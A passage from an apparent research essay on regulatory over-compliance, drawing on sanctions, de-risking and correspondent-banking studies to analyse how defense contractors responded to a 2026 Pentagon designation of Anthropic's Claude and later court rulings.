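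The FDIC Office of Inspector General describes a case in which regulators did press every supplier within their reach. Three FDIC-supervised banks offered refund anticipation loans, which are advances on a tax refund that customers usually get through a tax preparer. The FDIC asked all three in late 2009 and early 2010 to plan for ending the product, and by April 2012 all three had stopped. Although only three banks were involved, this took more than two years, a large staff, and more than letters. To build a case against one bank, the FDIC sent hundreds of examiners on unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states.

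A threat can also cover every counterparty without making them all leave. In Granovetter's cascade, each exit makes staying riskier. Choke Point shows an opposing incentive, because each exit also leaves customers for the remaining banks to win. If that gain grows faster than the risk, the withdrawals stop on their own.

For Anthropic's sales, t was well below 1 because the company could replace Lockheed Martin with a customer outside defense. For cloud services, t was close to 1 because the Hegseth Directive covered all three of the largest American providers. Anthropic kept its access to cloud services because c stayed near zero.

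## Trade, lending and payment data on sanctions and de-risking

US sanctions give researchers many more cases to study than Operation Choke Point, which put pressure on eleven large American banks for a few years. Sanctions have affected banks and exporters around the world for decades, and the reactions appear in trade statistics, central banks' loan records and the payment messages banks send each other. But nearly all of these cases begin with a binding rule and a known penalty. They can show how much further firms pull back than a rule requires, which is only indirect evidence of how firms react to a threat before any rule exists.

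### Telling caution from obedience

Suppose a German bank's loans in a country fall from €100 million before sanctions to €60 million a year later. Some borrowers may now be on a sanctions list, so the bank has to stop lending to them. Others may want to borrow less because the economy is shrinking. The bank may also have moved some loans to a foreign subsidiary that faces weaker controls. Only the rest of the fall is over-compliance, meaning lawful loans that customers wanted and the bank refused. If listed borrowers account for €20 million of the €40 million fall, weaker demand for €8 million and rerouted loans for €5 million, over-compliance accounts for the remaining €7 million, less than a fifth of the total.

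Researchers rarely see these amounts separately, so they look for dealings the rule doesn't cover, such as loans to unlisted companies or to neighboring countries. They can also compare banks that face different penalties for lending to the same borrowers. Interest rates help rule out weaker demand, because they tend to fall when borrowers want fewer loans and rise when banks become reluctant to lend.

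### Penalties and the fear of losing the dollar

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces US sanctions. Early and Peterson (2024), in *The Enforcement of U.S. Economic Sanctions and Global De-risking Behavior*, examined whether its penalties affect trade between other countries. They used data from 2003 to 2015 on trade between US-sanctioned countries and third countries. This trade declined significantly after US enforcement actions, even when the penalized firm came from neither country. For example, a fine on a British bank could be followed by a fall in trade between Brazil and Iran.

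Most trade between Brazil and Iran breaks no US law, so a fall in it is a better sign of over-compliance than a fall in US trade with Iran. Early and Peterson (2022) found in a companion study, *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?*, that penalties also reduce US trade with sanctioned states, but some of that fall may come from violators who begin to obey the law. The same is true of third countries to a lesser extent, because a Brazilian exporter can break US law by shipping American parts or taking payment in dollars. The result is also a correlation, so tighter sanctions could explain part of the drop if Washington punishes violators most often when it is tightening the sanctions themselves.

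According to the think tank CNAS (2019), OFAC took 153 enforcement actions against companies in 2003 and only 7 in 2018, while the average penalty rose from $22,858 to about $8.2 million. Those averages imply that total yearly penalties rose from about $3.5 million to $58 million, even though a company's chance of being penalized fell sharply.

Other banks remember the penalties against the French bank BNP Paribas. In June 2014 the Justice Department and OFAC imposed nearly $9 billion in penalties on it for moving dollars through the US financial system on behalf of clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* (Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry, 2025) reports that the bank also lost direct access to dollar clearing (the final settlement of dollar payments) for a year. According to The Conversation's *Financial sanctions*, $8.83 billion of the total was a forfeiture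 and only $140 million was a fine.

The exit condition p × s × R > b shows why such a case matters to a bank that has done nothing wrong. If its lawful customers in a risky country earn it $20 million a year, and a mistake could cost it $9 billion, it should drop them once the yearly risk of that penalty passes about 0.2 percent. BNP Paribas had broken the law, so a careful bank faces less risk. But OFAC can impose civil penalties without showing that a bank acted knowingly, and a mistake about who owns a customer may be enough. In 2022 S&P Global quoted Daniel Tannebaum, a sanctions consultant who had worked at OFAC, as saying that some banks that clear dollars for Western lenders still lawfully active in Russia had "just zero" appetite for indirect risk.

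Most penalties are far smaller than $9 billion. Berkowitz, Lezama and Nackley (2026), in *Sanctions, reputational losses and salience*, found that the average OFAC penalty on a listed financial firm from 2003 to 2023 was 0.07 percent of the firm's market value. Yet they estimate that the average US financial company spent $11.1 million in 2022 on complying with sanctions and related rules. OFAC penalized ten financial companies that year by an average of $3.3 million, which comes to about $8,000 per institution when spread over the 4,136 in their estimate. The gap between spending and penalties is hard to explain by fines alone, although it overstates the fear of OFAC, because the spending also covers money-laundering controls and because penalties would be more common if banks spent less.

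Damage to a firm's reputation may explain some over-compliance. Berkowitz and his coauthors studied share prices around 77 penalty announcements and compared each firm's fall in value with its fine. When people were searching the internet for OFAC unusually often, a firm with an above-median penalty lost a further 6.2 times the fine in market value within nine trading days. When few people were searching, there was no such loss. The researchers interpret the searches as a sign of public sympathy with the fight against financial crime. A contractor that kept Claude in March 2026 also faced heavy public attention, but opinion on Anthropic was much more divided, so the contractor would not necessarily have suffered the same loss of reputation.

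### Lawful loans to Russia after 2014

In July 2014, weeks after the BNP Paribas penalty, the United States imposed new sanctions on Russia over its annexation of Crimea, and the European Union soon did the same. The sanctions barred new loans of more than 90 days to a small group of large Russian firms, mainly in energy, finance and defense. Banks could still lend to almost any other Russian company, in any currency. These sanctions stayed in place until the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so Garofalo and his coauthors could study almost eight years in which most lending to Russia was lawful but risky.

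The dollar's share of international bank lending to Russia fell from 65 percent in 2014 to 25 percent in 2021, while the euro's share rose from 20 to 45 percent. Nothing in the sanctions favored the euro, but the authorities police the two currencies differently. The US government claims jurisdiction over nearly every international dollar payment because it passes through a bank in the United States, while the EU makes no such claim over payments in euros.

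If a Chinese bank lends dollars to a Russian company that is not on a sanctions list, each interest payment has to pass through an American bank. That bank may refuse the payment because it can't tell who really owns the borrower, or because it expects Washington to sanction the borrower soon. The payment can fail even though the lender and the borrower have both obeyed every rule. By early 2015, London lawyers were adding "currency-toggle" provisions to loan contracts with Russian borrowers.

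Garofalo and colleagues can rule out the main alternative explanations better than most studies can. All the growth in euro debt came from unlisted firms, which is evidence against listed firms having switched to euros to get round the sanctions. The same borrower also paid about 0.55 percentage points more for a dollar loan than for a comparable euro loan, while the volume of euro loans rose by about 95 percent relative to dollar loans. If Russian companies had just wanted fewer dollar loans, those loans should have become cheaper. The higher price and lower volume of dollar loans suggest that lenders had become reluctant to make them.

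Using records of all cross-border lending by banks in Britain, the study also found that banks with parent companies in sanctioning countries cut their lending to Russia by about 50 percent relative to other banks. This is weaker evidence of over-compliance because the total includes loans to listed firms, which the law prevented banks from renewing for long periods, so an unknown part of the cut was legally required. The move out of dollars doesn't have this problem. Banks from countries that had imposed no sanctions also moved out of dollars, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

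Most of these banks kept lending by switching to euros, which removed much of the risk at little cost. Anthropic's customers similarly reduced their risk by asking for shorter contracts and cancellation rights. The switch to euros also weakened the threat of sanctions. Before 2014, the United States and its allies could supervise close to 100 percent of international bank lending to Russia, either through their own banks or because the loans were in dollars. By the end of 2021, the share was about 74 percent.

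### Iran's neighbors and allies

While the Russian case concerns lawful customers inside a sanctioned country, Newman and Zhang (2024), in *Secondary effects of financial sanctions*, examined countries that were not targets. They compared multinational banks' lending before and after the 2010 sanctions on Iran and proposed two ways a bank's caution could spread.

One mechanism is called target leakage. A bank that lends to an importer in a country bordering Iran may worry that the goods or money will cross the border and that US investigators will hold the bank responsible. Lending to Iran's neighbors fell by about 14 percent. The other mechanism, political cascades, works through alliances. A bank may expect a government friendly to Iran to help Iran evade the sanctions, or to be sanctioned itself. Lending to states politically aligned with Iran fell by about 12 percent.

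Like the Choke Point study, this one used a difference-in-differences comparison, which can't easily separate the effect of sanctions from a shock confined to one region. The Arab uprisings began within months of the sanctions, so a bank might have left some of Iran's neighbors because of the unrest. But banks from offshore financial centers increased their lending to the neighbors by 32 percent and to Iran's political allies by 33 percent. That would be surprising if the borrowers had stopped wanting loans or if every lender thought the countries had become too dangerous. Offshore banks may have started from a small base, however, so these increases don't mean that they replaced all the lending that other banks withdrew.

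Both mechanisms have counterparts among AI companies. A software firm that builds its product on Claude is like Iran's neighbor. Another AI lab that refuses the any-lawful-use clause is more like a political ally, because customers could expect the Pentagon to punish it next.

### The same German bank in different places

Banks in Germany cut their lending to sanctioned countries by about 37 percent, but their foreign branches and subsidiaries often increased theirs, according to *Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2023). The paper used central bank records for 2002 to 2015, in which German banks report their foreign affiliates' lending as well as their own. If firms always did more than the rules required, the affiliates should have cut their lending too. A 2018 working-paper version drew on eleven sanctions episodes and put the cut by banks in Germany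 at 38 percent.

Some affiliates were in countries that had not imposed the sanctions, so their lending was lawful. Affiliates also lent more from countries that had formally adopted the sanctions but lacked strong institutions. The Conversation's article on the same research groups affiliates by whether their host country belongs to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Affiliates in non-member countries increased their positions by 95 percent relative to German banks in member countries, and affiliates in countries on the task force's blacklist increased theirs by 151 percent.

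These figures are relative, so they sound larger than the underlying changes. If banks inside the task force cut a position from €100 million to €63 million, an affiliate that ended up 95 percent higher than them would have gone from €100 million to about €123 million. Of the roughly €60 million difference, €37 million is the cut that the affiliate didn't make.

The 37 percent is not a measure of over-compliance either, because the sanctions prohibited some of the lending. Only what remains after subtracting that part is over-compliance. If listed borrowers had held 20 percent of the loans, over-compliance would be at most 17 percentage points. If they had held 37 percent or more, the banks might only have done what the sanctions required.

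The differences between affiliates are more informative, because the parent companies were the same. A German bank in Frankfurt has expensive staff, strict data-protection law to follow and a regulator likely to notice a violation. Its subsidiary in a country with weak enforcement faces a much lower p and has cheaper checks, while the profit from the loan may be just as high. Efing and colleagues' results are consistent with banks comparing costs and profits in each location, and they count against a general tendency to over-comply.

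Evidence on other kinds of firms also fits this. *To Comply or Not to Comply* studied companies in neutral countries during the sanctions on Russia and found that those selling more to the sanctioning countries complied more, while those buying more of their inputs abroad rerouted banned products to Russia. A large export business in America or Europe corresponds to a large R.

Studies can also disagree on how sanctions affect finance in countries close to the target or trading heavily with it. Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch (2017), in *You're Banned! The Effect of Sanctions on German Cross-Border Financial Flows*, found that financial flows between Germany and the target's major trading partners rose when the EU imposed sanctions without the United Nations, which they interpret as evasion. Newman and Zhang found that lending to Iran's neighbors fell. The studies cover different groups of countries,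 but the difference in who enforced the sanctions probably matters more. The United States was threatening foreign banks over Iran, while the EU usually leaves enforcement to its member states and does not claim authority over foreigners.

### The decline of correspondent banking

Most banks have no branch in most countries, so to pay someone abroad they use a correspondent bank, which holds an account for them and makes payments there on their behalf. A bank that loses its correspondents can become unable to serve any customer who trades abroad, even if the trade is lawful.

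The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has counted these relationships using data from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. Its yearly review ended with the figures for 2022, according to its *CPMI quantitative review of correspondent banking data*. The BIS's *CPMI correspondent banking chartpack* (2023) gives the changes since 2011.

| Region | Active correspondents, 2011 to 2022 | Active correspondents for dollar payments |
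|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47.1% | −49.9% |
| Oceania | −37.8% | −55.1% |
| Africa | −34.2% | −40.9% |
| Europe except Eastern Europe | −34.2% | −41.4% |
| Eastern Europe | −34.0% | −45.6% |
| Asia | −29.9% | −39.1% |
| North America | −19.4% | −19.1% |

Falling demand can't explain the decline in correspondent banking relationships. In his speech *Cross-border payments* (2025), Smets, a senior BIS economist, notes that payment volumes rose while correspondents withdrew everywhere. The BIS's *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed* (2021) reports that the number of relationships fell by 4 percent in 2020, while the value of payments grew by 7 percent.

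Fear of sanctions explains only part of the loss of correspondent banks. Western Europe lost 31 percent and West Africa only 23 percent, the opposite of what one would expect if banks were mainly avoiding countries with a high risk of financial crime. Melanesia, the group of Pacific islands that includes Fiji, lost 63 percent without being a target of sanctions. Its banks bring a correspondent so little revenue that even the ordinary cost of checking them may be too high. In the exit condition, b is close to zero there, so a tiny p is enough for a correspondent to leave.

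The dollar figures are somewhat closer to what fear of US enforcement would produce. In Eastern Europe the number of dollar correspondents fell by 46 percent, compared with 36 percent for the euro and 19 percent for the pound. But in East Africa the euro lost more correspondents than the dollar. The counts also don't show whether a bank ended a relationship because it feared a fine or because it was merging two offices or moving its business to fewer partners.

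The damage to customers is better documented than the banks' motives. In *Broken Relationships*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues matched the loss of correspondent services at banks in emerging Europe with the exports of those banks' corporate clients. Exports fell significantly, especially at small and medium-sized firms. The firms made up only part of the loss by selling more at home, so their revenue and employment fell, and some closed. Countries more exposed to the withdrawal also exported less in total.

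Small American firms that lost credit during Choke Point mostly found another lender. These exporters had more trouble, probably because switching banks didn't help much if other local banks were also losing correspondents. A supplier several steps away from the threatened firm can therefore suffer more than a direct supplier.

### Executive Order 14114 and foreign banks

Executive Order 14114, which President Biden signed on December 22, 2023, allowed the Treasury to cut a foreign bank off from the US financial system for handling significant transactions that involved Russia's military-industrial base. A bank in Istanbul or Shanghai could lose its American accounts even over a payment in lira or yuan that broke no local law. In June 2024 the Treasury widened its definition of the military-industrial base to cover everyone it had blocked under the main sanctions order on Russia, including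 large Russian banks. A foreign bank could try to check each Russian payment against this definition, or it could refuse Russian payments in general.

In July 2025, The Moscow Times' *Kyrgyz Banks Tighten Restrictions on Russian Transactions Amid U.S. Sanctions Pressure* reported that several major banks in Kyrgyzstan had curtailed or suspended transactions involving Russian companies because they feared secondary sanctions. Payments took longer, fees had doubled and some transfers had stopped. The banks were giving up valuable business, since Russia accounts for more than 90 percent of Kyrgyzstan's cross-border payments. The doubled fees suggest that some of them kept Russian customers and charged for the risk. Mondaq's *Secondary OFAC Sanctions*, a legal note, lists de-risking by banks in China, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey among the trends of this period.

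News reports can't show how much of the refused business was lawful, and some of it may have been the trade in military goods that the order was meant to stop. Matvos and Neiman (2026) offer a better test in *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network*. They followed banks' correspondent relationships from 2021 to 2025 and looked separately at unsanctioned banks in Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar. These banks' connections in dollars, euros and pounds declined, although the banks should have gained business from their sanctioned competitors if correspondents were only obeying the rules.

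Banks that Washington or its allies sanctioned fared far worse than unsanctioned banks. The share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87 to 28 percent, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, and they lost yuan correspondents as well. The unsanctioned banks turned to the yuan. In 2021 the shortest payment route from a Belarusian bank to a bank abroad was almost never in yuan, but by 2025 it was for about 20 percent of foreign institutions, a larger share than for the dollar. Outside the four heavily sanctioned countries, the yuan gained only about 1 percentage point.

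These results can't isolate the effect of the 2023 order, because sanctions on the four countries were growing throughout the period. *The new iron curtain*, a trade press article by Thompson, reports that Central Asia's banks were losing correspondents long before the war, partly because of rising compliance costs. Yet the BIS counted 14 percent more active correspondents for the region in 2022, the first year of the war, and 18 percent more for dollar payments. Trade that could no longer go directly to Russia was probably passing through its neighbors. Banks were willing to serve that trade, or didn't recognize it, until Washington threatened them more directly.

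Of these cases, the order is the closest to Hegseth's post because its threat is general. It named no bank in Kyrgyzstan, and most banks that pulled back had received no penalty. But the banks knew which agency could punish them, under what authority and how, and they had seen what happened to BNP Paribas. Contractors reading the Hegseth Directive had no comparable precedent. They also had less time, since four days passed between Hegseth's post and the formal designation, while Kyrgyz banks were still tightening their restrictions 19 months after the order.

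## What compliance officers say, and whether reassurance restores business

Trade and payment records show where firms withdrew, but researchers usually have to infer why. Some have interviewed the people who make these decisions. The interviews are about banks and predate the Anthropic dispute, but they help explain why official reassurance often fails to bring lost business back.

### Three interview studies

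In 2011, South African law let banks use simpler identity checks for a basic account aimed at people with low incomes, but banks kept using stricter ones. A bank gives up lawful business this way whenever a customer lacks the extra documents. Researchers held loosely structured interviews with compliance officers to learn their reasons. Compliance staff and regulators then refined and endorsed the findings at two workshops.

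*‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* (de Koker and Casanovas, 2024) lists the fourteen reasons that emerged. Officers feared penalties for the bank and for themselves, including damage to their careers. This fits the earlier prediction that compliance officers will readily recommend refusing risky relationships, from which they gain little. Other reasons had little to do with punishment. Simpler checks required expensive changes to computer systems, and managers preferred one strict procedure to letting counter staff use their judgment.

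One of the fourteen is very close to anticipatory over-compliance. Officers expected South African law to become stricter because it did not yet meet the standards of the Financial Action Task Force. They designed their checks for the stricter rules because rebuilding a system later would be costly. A contractor that removed Claude from Pentagon work on March 1, 2026, two days before the formal designation, could have reasoned the same way.

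Mallard and Hanson, in *Embedded extraterritoriality*, interviewed compliance officers at global banks, former US Treasury and State Department officials, and people at bodies such as the World Bank. They do not say how many people they interviewed. They found that US sanctions come to govern payments outside the United States partly through software. A bank can set its software to check each payment only against the sanctions lists that apply where the payment takes place, or against every list. The second setting is safer for the bank, and it gives US law worldwide effect.

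Many of the large banks had settled sanctions cases with US authorities and had to accept outside monitors. A bank could have more than fifty monitors in its offices, and they could ask at any moment to see what an employee was working on. One interviewee put the monitors' labor cost at over $15 million a year. Compliance officers also couldn't delete the record of their searches. If an officer tried a new setting and a hundred new names appeared, a regulator could later ask why the bank had not investigated each one. Officers therefore rarely experimented, and had little chance to find out whether other settings would block fewer lawful customers.

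*Time to act* (Moret, 2021) draws on interviews with more than 30 specialists in sanctions, banking, regulation and humanitarian work from early 2018 to early 2021, and on a review of over 40 initiatives and research projects. It attributes banks' withdrawal to stricter rules, larger fines, and the confusion and cost of complying with several sets of rules at once. Shippers, insurers, courier companies and suppliers of food and medicine behave similarly.

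All three studies list fines and the cost of compliance as reasons for caution. None reports how many respondents gave each reason, so they can't show whether fear of a regulator matters more than, say, an old computer system. Officers disagree about whether their caution does any good. One in South Africa thought it "right and desirable that banks should be conservative". One at a global bank called the screening "a fruitless exercise", because money that banks refuse in one African country moves to a neighbouring country they consider safer.

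These accounts may overstate the role of regulators. A bank that drops a customer for earning it too little may prefer to blame the rules. De Koker and Casanovas point out that banks often cite the cost of checking a customer but rarely disclose the calculation, if they have made one. An expert whom Mallard and Hanson interviewed said that banks take the rules seriously only under public or judicial scrutiny, because they don't want to lose profitable customers. On the other hand, regulators attended the South African workshops, so officers there may have softened their criticism. Interviews are therefore more useful for identifying banks' motives than for measuring how much each one matters.

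Attempts to remove the fear provide another test. If fear of punishment is what keeps a bank away, credible relief should bring it back.

### Official encouragement and the return to Iran

In October 2014 the Financial Action Task Force warned banks against "the wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer". Banks had been closing the accounts of money-transfer companies, including Dahabshiil, which carried payments from Somalis in Britain to their families. The warning had little effect. American authorities had imposed the BNP Paribas penalty four months earlier, and large fines continued. De Koker and Casanovas conclude that enforcement influenced banks far more than such statements did. Supervisors also seldom asked banks to justify refusing a customer, which suggested that refusals didn't much concern them.

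Iran was a larger test of whether reassurance restores business. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the United States lifted most of its secondary sanctions in January 2016, so European banks could again finance much of Iran's trade. American banks still could not, and dollar payments remained banned. In May, Secretary of State John Kerry told European bankers in London that they had nothing to fear if they made their normal checks. HSBC refused to take on Iranian business almost at once. Its chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, who had earlier run sanctions policy at the US Treasury, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that banks had no assurance about how American regulators and prosecutors would later treat such business.

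HSBC had particular reason to be cautious. In 2012 it had paid $1.92 billion to settle charges over sanctions and money laundering. The agreement suspended its prosecution as long as it met certain conditions, and a monitor was still checking its compliance. If HSBC had mistakenly served a company that secretly belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who remained under sanctions, prosecutors could have revived the case. Kerry could do little about that risk because he did not control the Justice Department or New York's bank regulator.

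De Koker and Casanovas note that a customer's bad reputation can also outlast the sanctions. Some of the reluctance came from Iran, where, according to Mallard and Hanson, many bankers were unwilling to install the screening software that global banks expect, because they feared data leaks and sabotage.

Other business did return. The EU's trade in goods with Iran rose from about €8 billion in 2015 to about €21 billion in 2017, and a few smaller banks, such as Austria's Oberbank, agreed to finance exports. This is what the exit condition predicts for firms with little American revenue to lose. But much of the recovery came from the end of the EU's own embargo on Iranian oil, which had been legally binding, so the trade figures don't measure how much over-compliance the relief reversed.

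President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and had fully restored the secondary sanctions by November. Oberbank gave up its plans. The large banks that had ignored Kerry avoided the cost of entering a market and leaving it two years later.

### The EU blocking statute

The EU responded in August 2018 by extending its 1996 blocking statute to the renewed US sanctions on Iran. The statute forbids European firms to comply with the US laws it lists. Foreign judgments based on those laws have no effect in the EU, and firms can sue for damages the laws cause them. A firm can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would cause it serious harm.

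Firms left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project after explaining that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing. Each member state sets its own penalty for breaking the statute, and Germany's maximum was €500,000. Suppose a German company thinks it has a 10 percent chance of paying that fine if it leaves Iran, and a 1 percent chance of losing €1 billion of American business if it stays. Its expected loss is €50,000 from leaving and €10 million from staying.

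The statute is also hard to enforce because a firm can leave Iran for ordinary commercial reasons, or claim to. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Iran's Bank Melli without giving a reason. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States at the time. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2021 that a firm can normally end a contract without explanation. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the firm was obeying the American sanctions, the firm must prove it had another reason.

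### Exemptions, comfort letters and fair banking

A humanitarian exemption makes clear that certain trade remains legal. US sanctions on Iran have long allowed sales of food and medicine, yet Moret finds that exemptions typically fail to secure people's access to health care and other essential goods. The bank must still check the seller, the buyer and the other banks involved, and its fee may not cover the cost.

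With a comfort letter, an authority goes further and tells a bank that a particular transaction will not count as a violation. The US Treasury gave a similar assurance for Switzerland's payment channel for Iran, which opened in 2020, telling the Swiss bank involved that its payments complied with American law. A trial payment covered about €2.3 million of cancer and transplant drugs. France, Germany and Britain had set up their own channel, INSTEX, a year earlier, but had no such assurance from Washington. INSTEX completed one transaction, and its owners closed it in 2023, blaming Iranian obstruction.

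In 2021, Moret judged that such channels had had limited success because of weak political support and continued fear of US sanctions. The Treasury's assurance probably helped the Swiss shipment go ahead, but it did not help banks that had no letter.

American regulators have tried to reassure banks about domestic customers. Examiners could cite reputational risk, the idea that Operation Choke Point relied on, to criticize a bank for serving a lawful customer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining banks for reputational risk in March 2025, and the Federal Reserve did the same in June. In August President Trump signed an order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, requiring regulators to remove the concept from their guidance and to look for banks that had refused customers over their politics, religion or lawful business.

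There is little evidence so far that the order led banks to take customers back. Citigroup dropped its restrictions on retailers that sell firearms in June 2025, citing concerns about fair access to banking. It did so two months before the order, so it may again have been anticipating a rule, this time one that would punish it for refusing customers. But the policy change doesn't show how many retailers opened accounts, and banks rarely publish how many customers they drop or why. Money-laundering rules also remain in force, so a bank that no longer cites its reputation can still call the same customer a financial-crime risk.

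### Contractors after the injunction

The injunction of March 26, 2026 gave Anthropic's counterparties an order binding the officials who had made the threat, which Kerry could not give the banks. But the Pentagon's chief technology officer immediately said that the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*. He was partly right, because the section 4713 designation remained in force for Pentagon work. CIO.com's *Anthropic wins reprieve against US DoD ban* (2026) presented the ruling as extra time for contractors to assess their AI suppliers.

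Civilian agencies quickly returned to Claude. On April 3, a day after the injunction took effect, the General Services Administration restored Claude to its chat service and contract catalog, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Swift (2026) reported in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* that by April 6 federal workers were learning they could log in again. Agencies also adopted Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, that spring. The agencies had left because of an order and returned when a court blocked it, so their return is weak evidence of how private firms respond to reassurance.

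Private vendors described more lasting worries in Nextgov/FCW's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout* (2026). Labrynth, whose software speeds up permits and compliance paperwork, had built its products on Claude. After the president's post, it moved them all to Google's Gemini but kept Claude for its own coding and design work. The post addressed only federal agencies, so Labrynth went further than the law required for any private customers it had. It had not switched back when Nextgov/FCW published the story, but the injunction had not yet taken effect, so this is weak evidence that reassurance failed.

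The anonymous sources in the same story reveal more about motives. One feared that the administration might use suspension and debarment, which bar a company from all federal contracts, against firms that were not "in lockstep" with its priorities. Contractors also worried that officials would examine their past decisions and public positions. Another source said that member companies kept asking for official guidance but that none existed. A senior official, by contrast, described the government as a "disciplined buyer" and said most companies were adapting, which would have given contractors little reassurance.

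On April 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, which left the status of Claude Code unclear. The law firm A&O Shearman had warned that an aggressive reading of the contract rules could cover software that engineers write with Claude Code for a Pentagon system.

By July contractors had to answer in writing. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes requests that differed between agencies and even between offices of one agency. Some had checkboxes for stating whether a contractor used Anthropic's products on a covered contract, worded so poorly that a contractor could arguably tick either one. The Air Force Research Laboratory's July 9 request, which Breaking Defense (2026) reported, was part of the same round of requests.

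Prime contractors then wrote their own versions for subcontractors. Some let a subcontractor either certify, after auditing its systems and suppliers, that it had no Anthropic products, or commit to removing them all by a fixed date. Neither option suits a company that lawfully keeps Claude for civilian customers. Other questionnaires covered plans to adopt Anthropic's products, and some requests went to contractors whose contracts didn't contain the relevant clause. Many questionnaires cited the law against false statements, so a careless answer could also lead to prosecution. A company may therefore be safer giving up Claude entirely than certifying exactly where it uses it.

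This is the best evidence that over-compliance continued after the government had conceded the point in court, though it shows what prime contractors demanded, not how many subcontractors complied. Mayer Brown advised its clients to resist these demands by certifying only what they had verified, explaining where they meant to keep using Claude, and asking for the legal basis of any request that went beyond their contract.

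Other lawyers focused on contingency planning. National Law Review's *The Government's Attempted Anthropic Ban* (August 3, 2026) told contractors not to assume that the injunction had settled the matter. It advised them to list their uses of Claude and plan how to replace it, but said this did "not necessarily require abandoning Anthropic today". Later in August, the district court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, which should have made civilian use of Claude look safer.

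The appeals court's September 25 ruling for the Pentagon, however, gave contractors more reason for caution. Civilian use remained lawful, but after the ruling Blank Rome's lawyers wrote in Law360 about the option of dropping Anthropic entirely. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* added that contractors might become more careful about publicizing disputes with the Pentagon.

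The advice came from different firms and doesn't show what their clients did, so we can't conclude from it that bad news moved contractors more than good news. Lawyers also earn fees from audits and contingency plans, much as the large consulting firms profited from the compliance programs that Mallard and Hanson studied. A contractor that had returned to Claude would have had good reason not to announce it.

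### What a reassurance has to cover

Even a good reassurance restores less business than the threat removed, because switching back costs money. The large contractor from the earlier example stands to lose $100 million and values Claude at $0.6 million a year. Suppose $0.2 million of that value is the yearly share of the cost of switching away. Once the contractor has switched, Claude's advantage falls to $0.4 million, and moving back would cost another $0.2 million. The contractor left when the risk of punishment passed 0.6 percent, but it will return only if the risk falls below 0.2 percent. A concession in court that cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.4 percent would keep a similar contractor that had not yet switched, but it would not bring this one back.

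How much a reassurance lowers the risk depends largely on who gives it, how long it lasts and what kinds of punishment it rules out.

| Reassurance | Did its giver control the punishment? | Did it bind successors? | Did it protect future business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerry's assurance to European banks, 2016 | Only in part | No | No |
| EU blocking statute, extended in 2018 | No, Washington did | Yes, until the EU amends it | No |
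| US Treasury's assurance to a Swiss bank, 2020 | Largely | No | Only for approved payments |
| Fair-banking order, 2025 | Yes, for federal bank regulators | No | In part, by removing one ground for criticism |
| Injunction for Anthropic, March 2026 | It could stop the blocked measures | Yes, unless a court lifts it | No |

The Swiss bank had a promise from the agency that would have investigated it. For a defense contractor, the nearest equivalent is a promise from the officials who award and renew its contracts. The statements on March 24 came from Justice Department lawyers, who don't choose the Pentagon's suppliers.

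How long relief lasts matters most to firms that have to invest before they benefit. Sanctions relief for Iran lasted 28 months, too short for a bank that must first hire staff and build new controls. A contractor can start using Claude again much faster, so it needs a shorter guarantee. But the contractor may hold Pentagon contracts for many years, and a later secretary could hold its use of Claude against it.

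The risk of losing future contracts without explanation is the hardest to remove. An injunction can stop the Pentagon from enforcing a ban but can't make it choose a particular contractor. The Telekom ruling suggests a partial remedy. Under a similar rule for procurement, officials would have to prove they had another reason whenever the evidence suggested they had rejected a contractor over its civilian use of Claude.

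Without such a rule, a contractor can follow Mayer Brown's advice and ask its contracting officer to confirm how far the restriction extends. A clear written answer from that officer, who has influence over the contract, would work somewhat like a comfort letter. But by asking, the contractor also reveals that it uses Claude, which a nervous company may prefer to keep quiet.

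## How courts have judged pressure applied through third parties

A contractor that would rather stay quiet than ask about Claude is unlikely to sue. Anthropic had much more to lose and did sue, but a company in its position has to explain why the government is responsible for customers who left by choice. American courts have faced that question since the 1960s, mostly in cases about speech. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish or suppress speech, and the Supreme Court has held that officials also can't coerce someone else into doing so for them.

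### Books, credit cards and insurance

Rhode Island's Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth sent lists of objectionable books and magazines to Max Silverstein & Sons, a wholesaler that distributed several publishers' paperbacks in the state. In its notices, the commission thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation, reminded it that the commission could recommend obscenity prosecutions, and mentioned that the police had the lists. A police officer then visited to ask what the firm had done in response. Silverstein stopped filling orders for the listed books and returned unsold copies, although no court had found the books obscene.

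In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that Silverstein could have ignored the commission's advice. Although the commission had no power to ban a book, the Court reasoned that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. It also let the publishers sue, even though the commission had sent its notices to the wholesaler. The Court reasoned that a distributor that can't sell a few titles loses too little to bother with a lawsuit, while the publisher has more at stake. The exit condition p × s × R > b likewise implies that a counterparty with a small b will sooner give up the target than fight for it.

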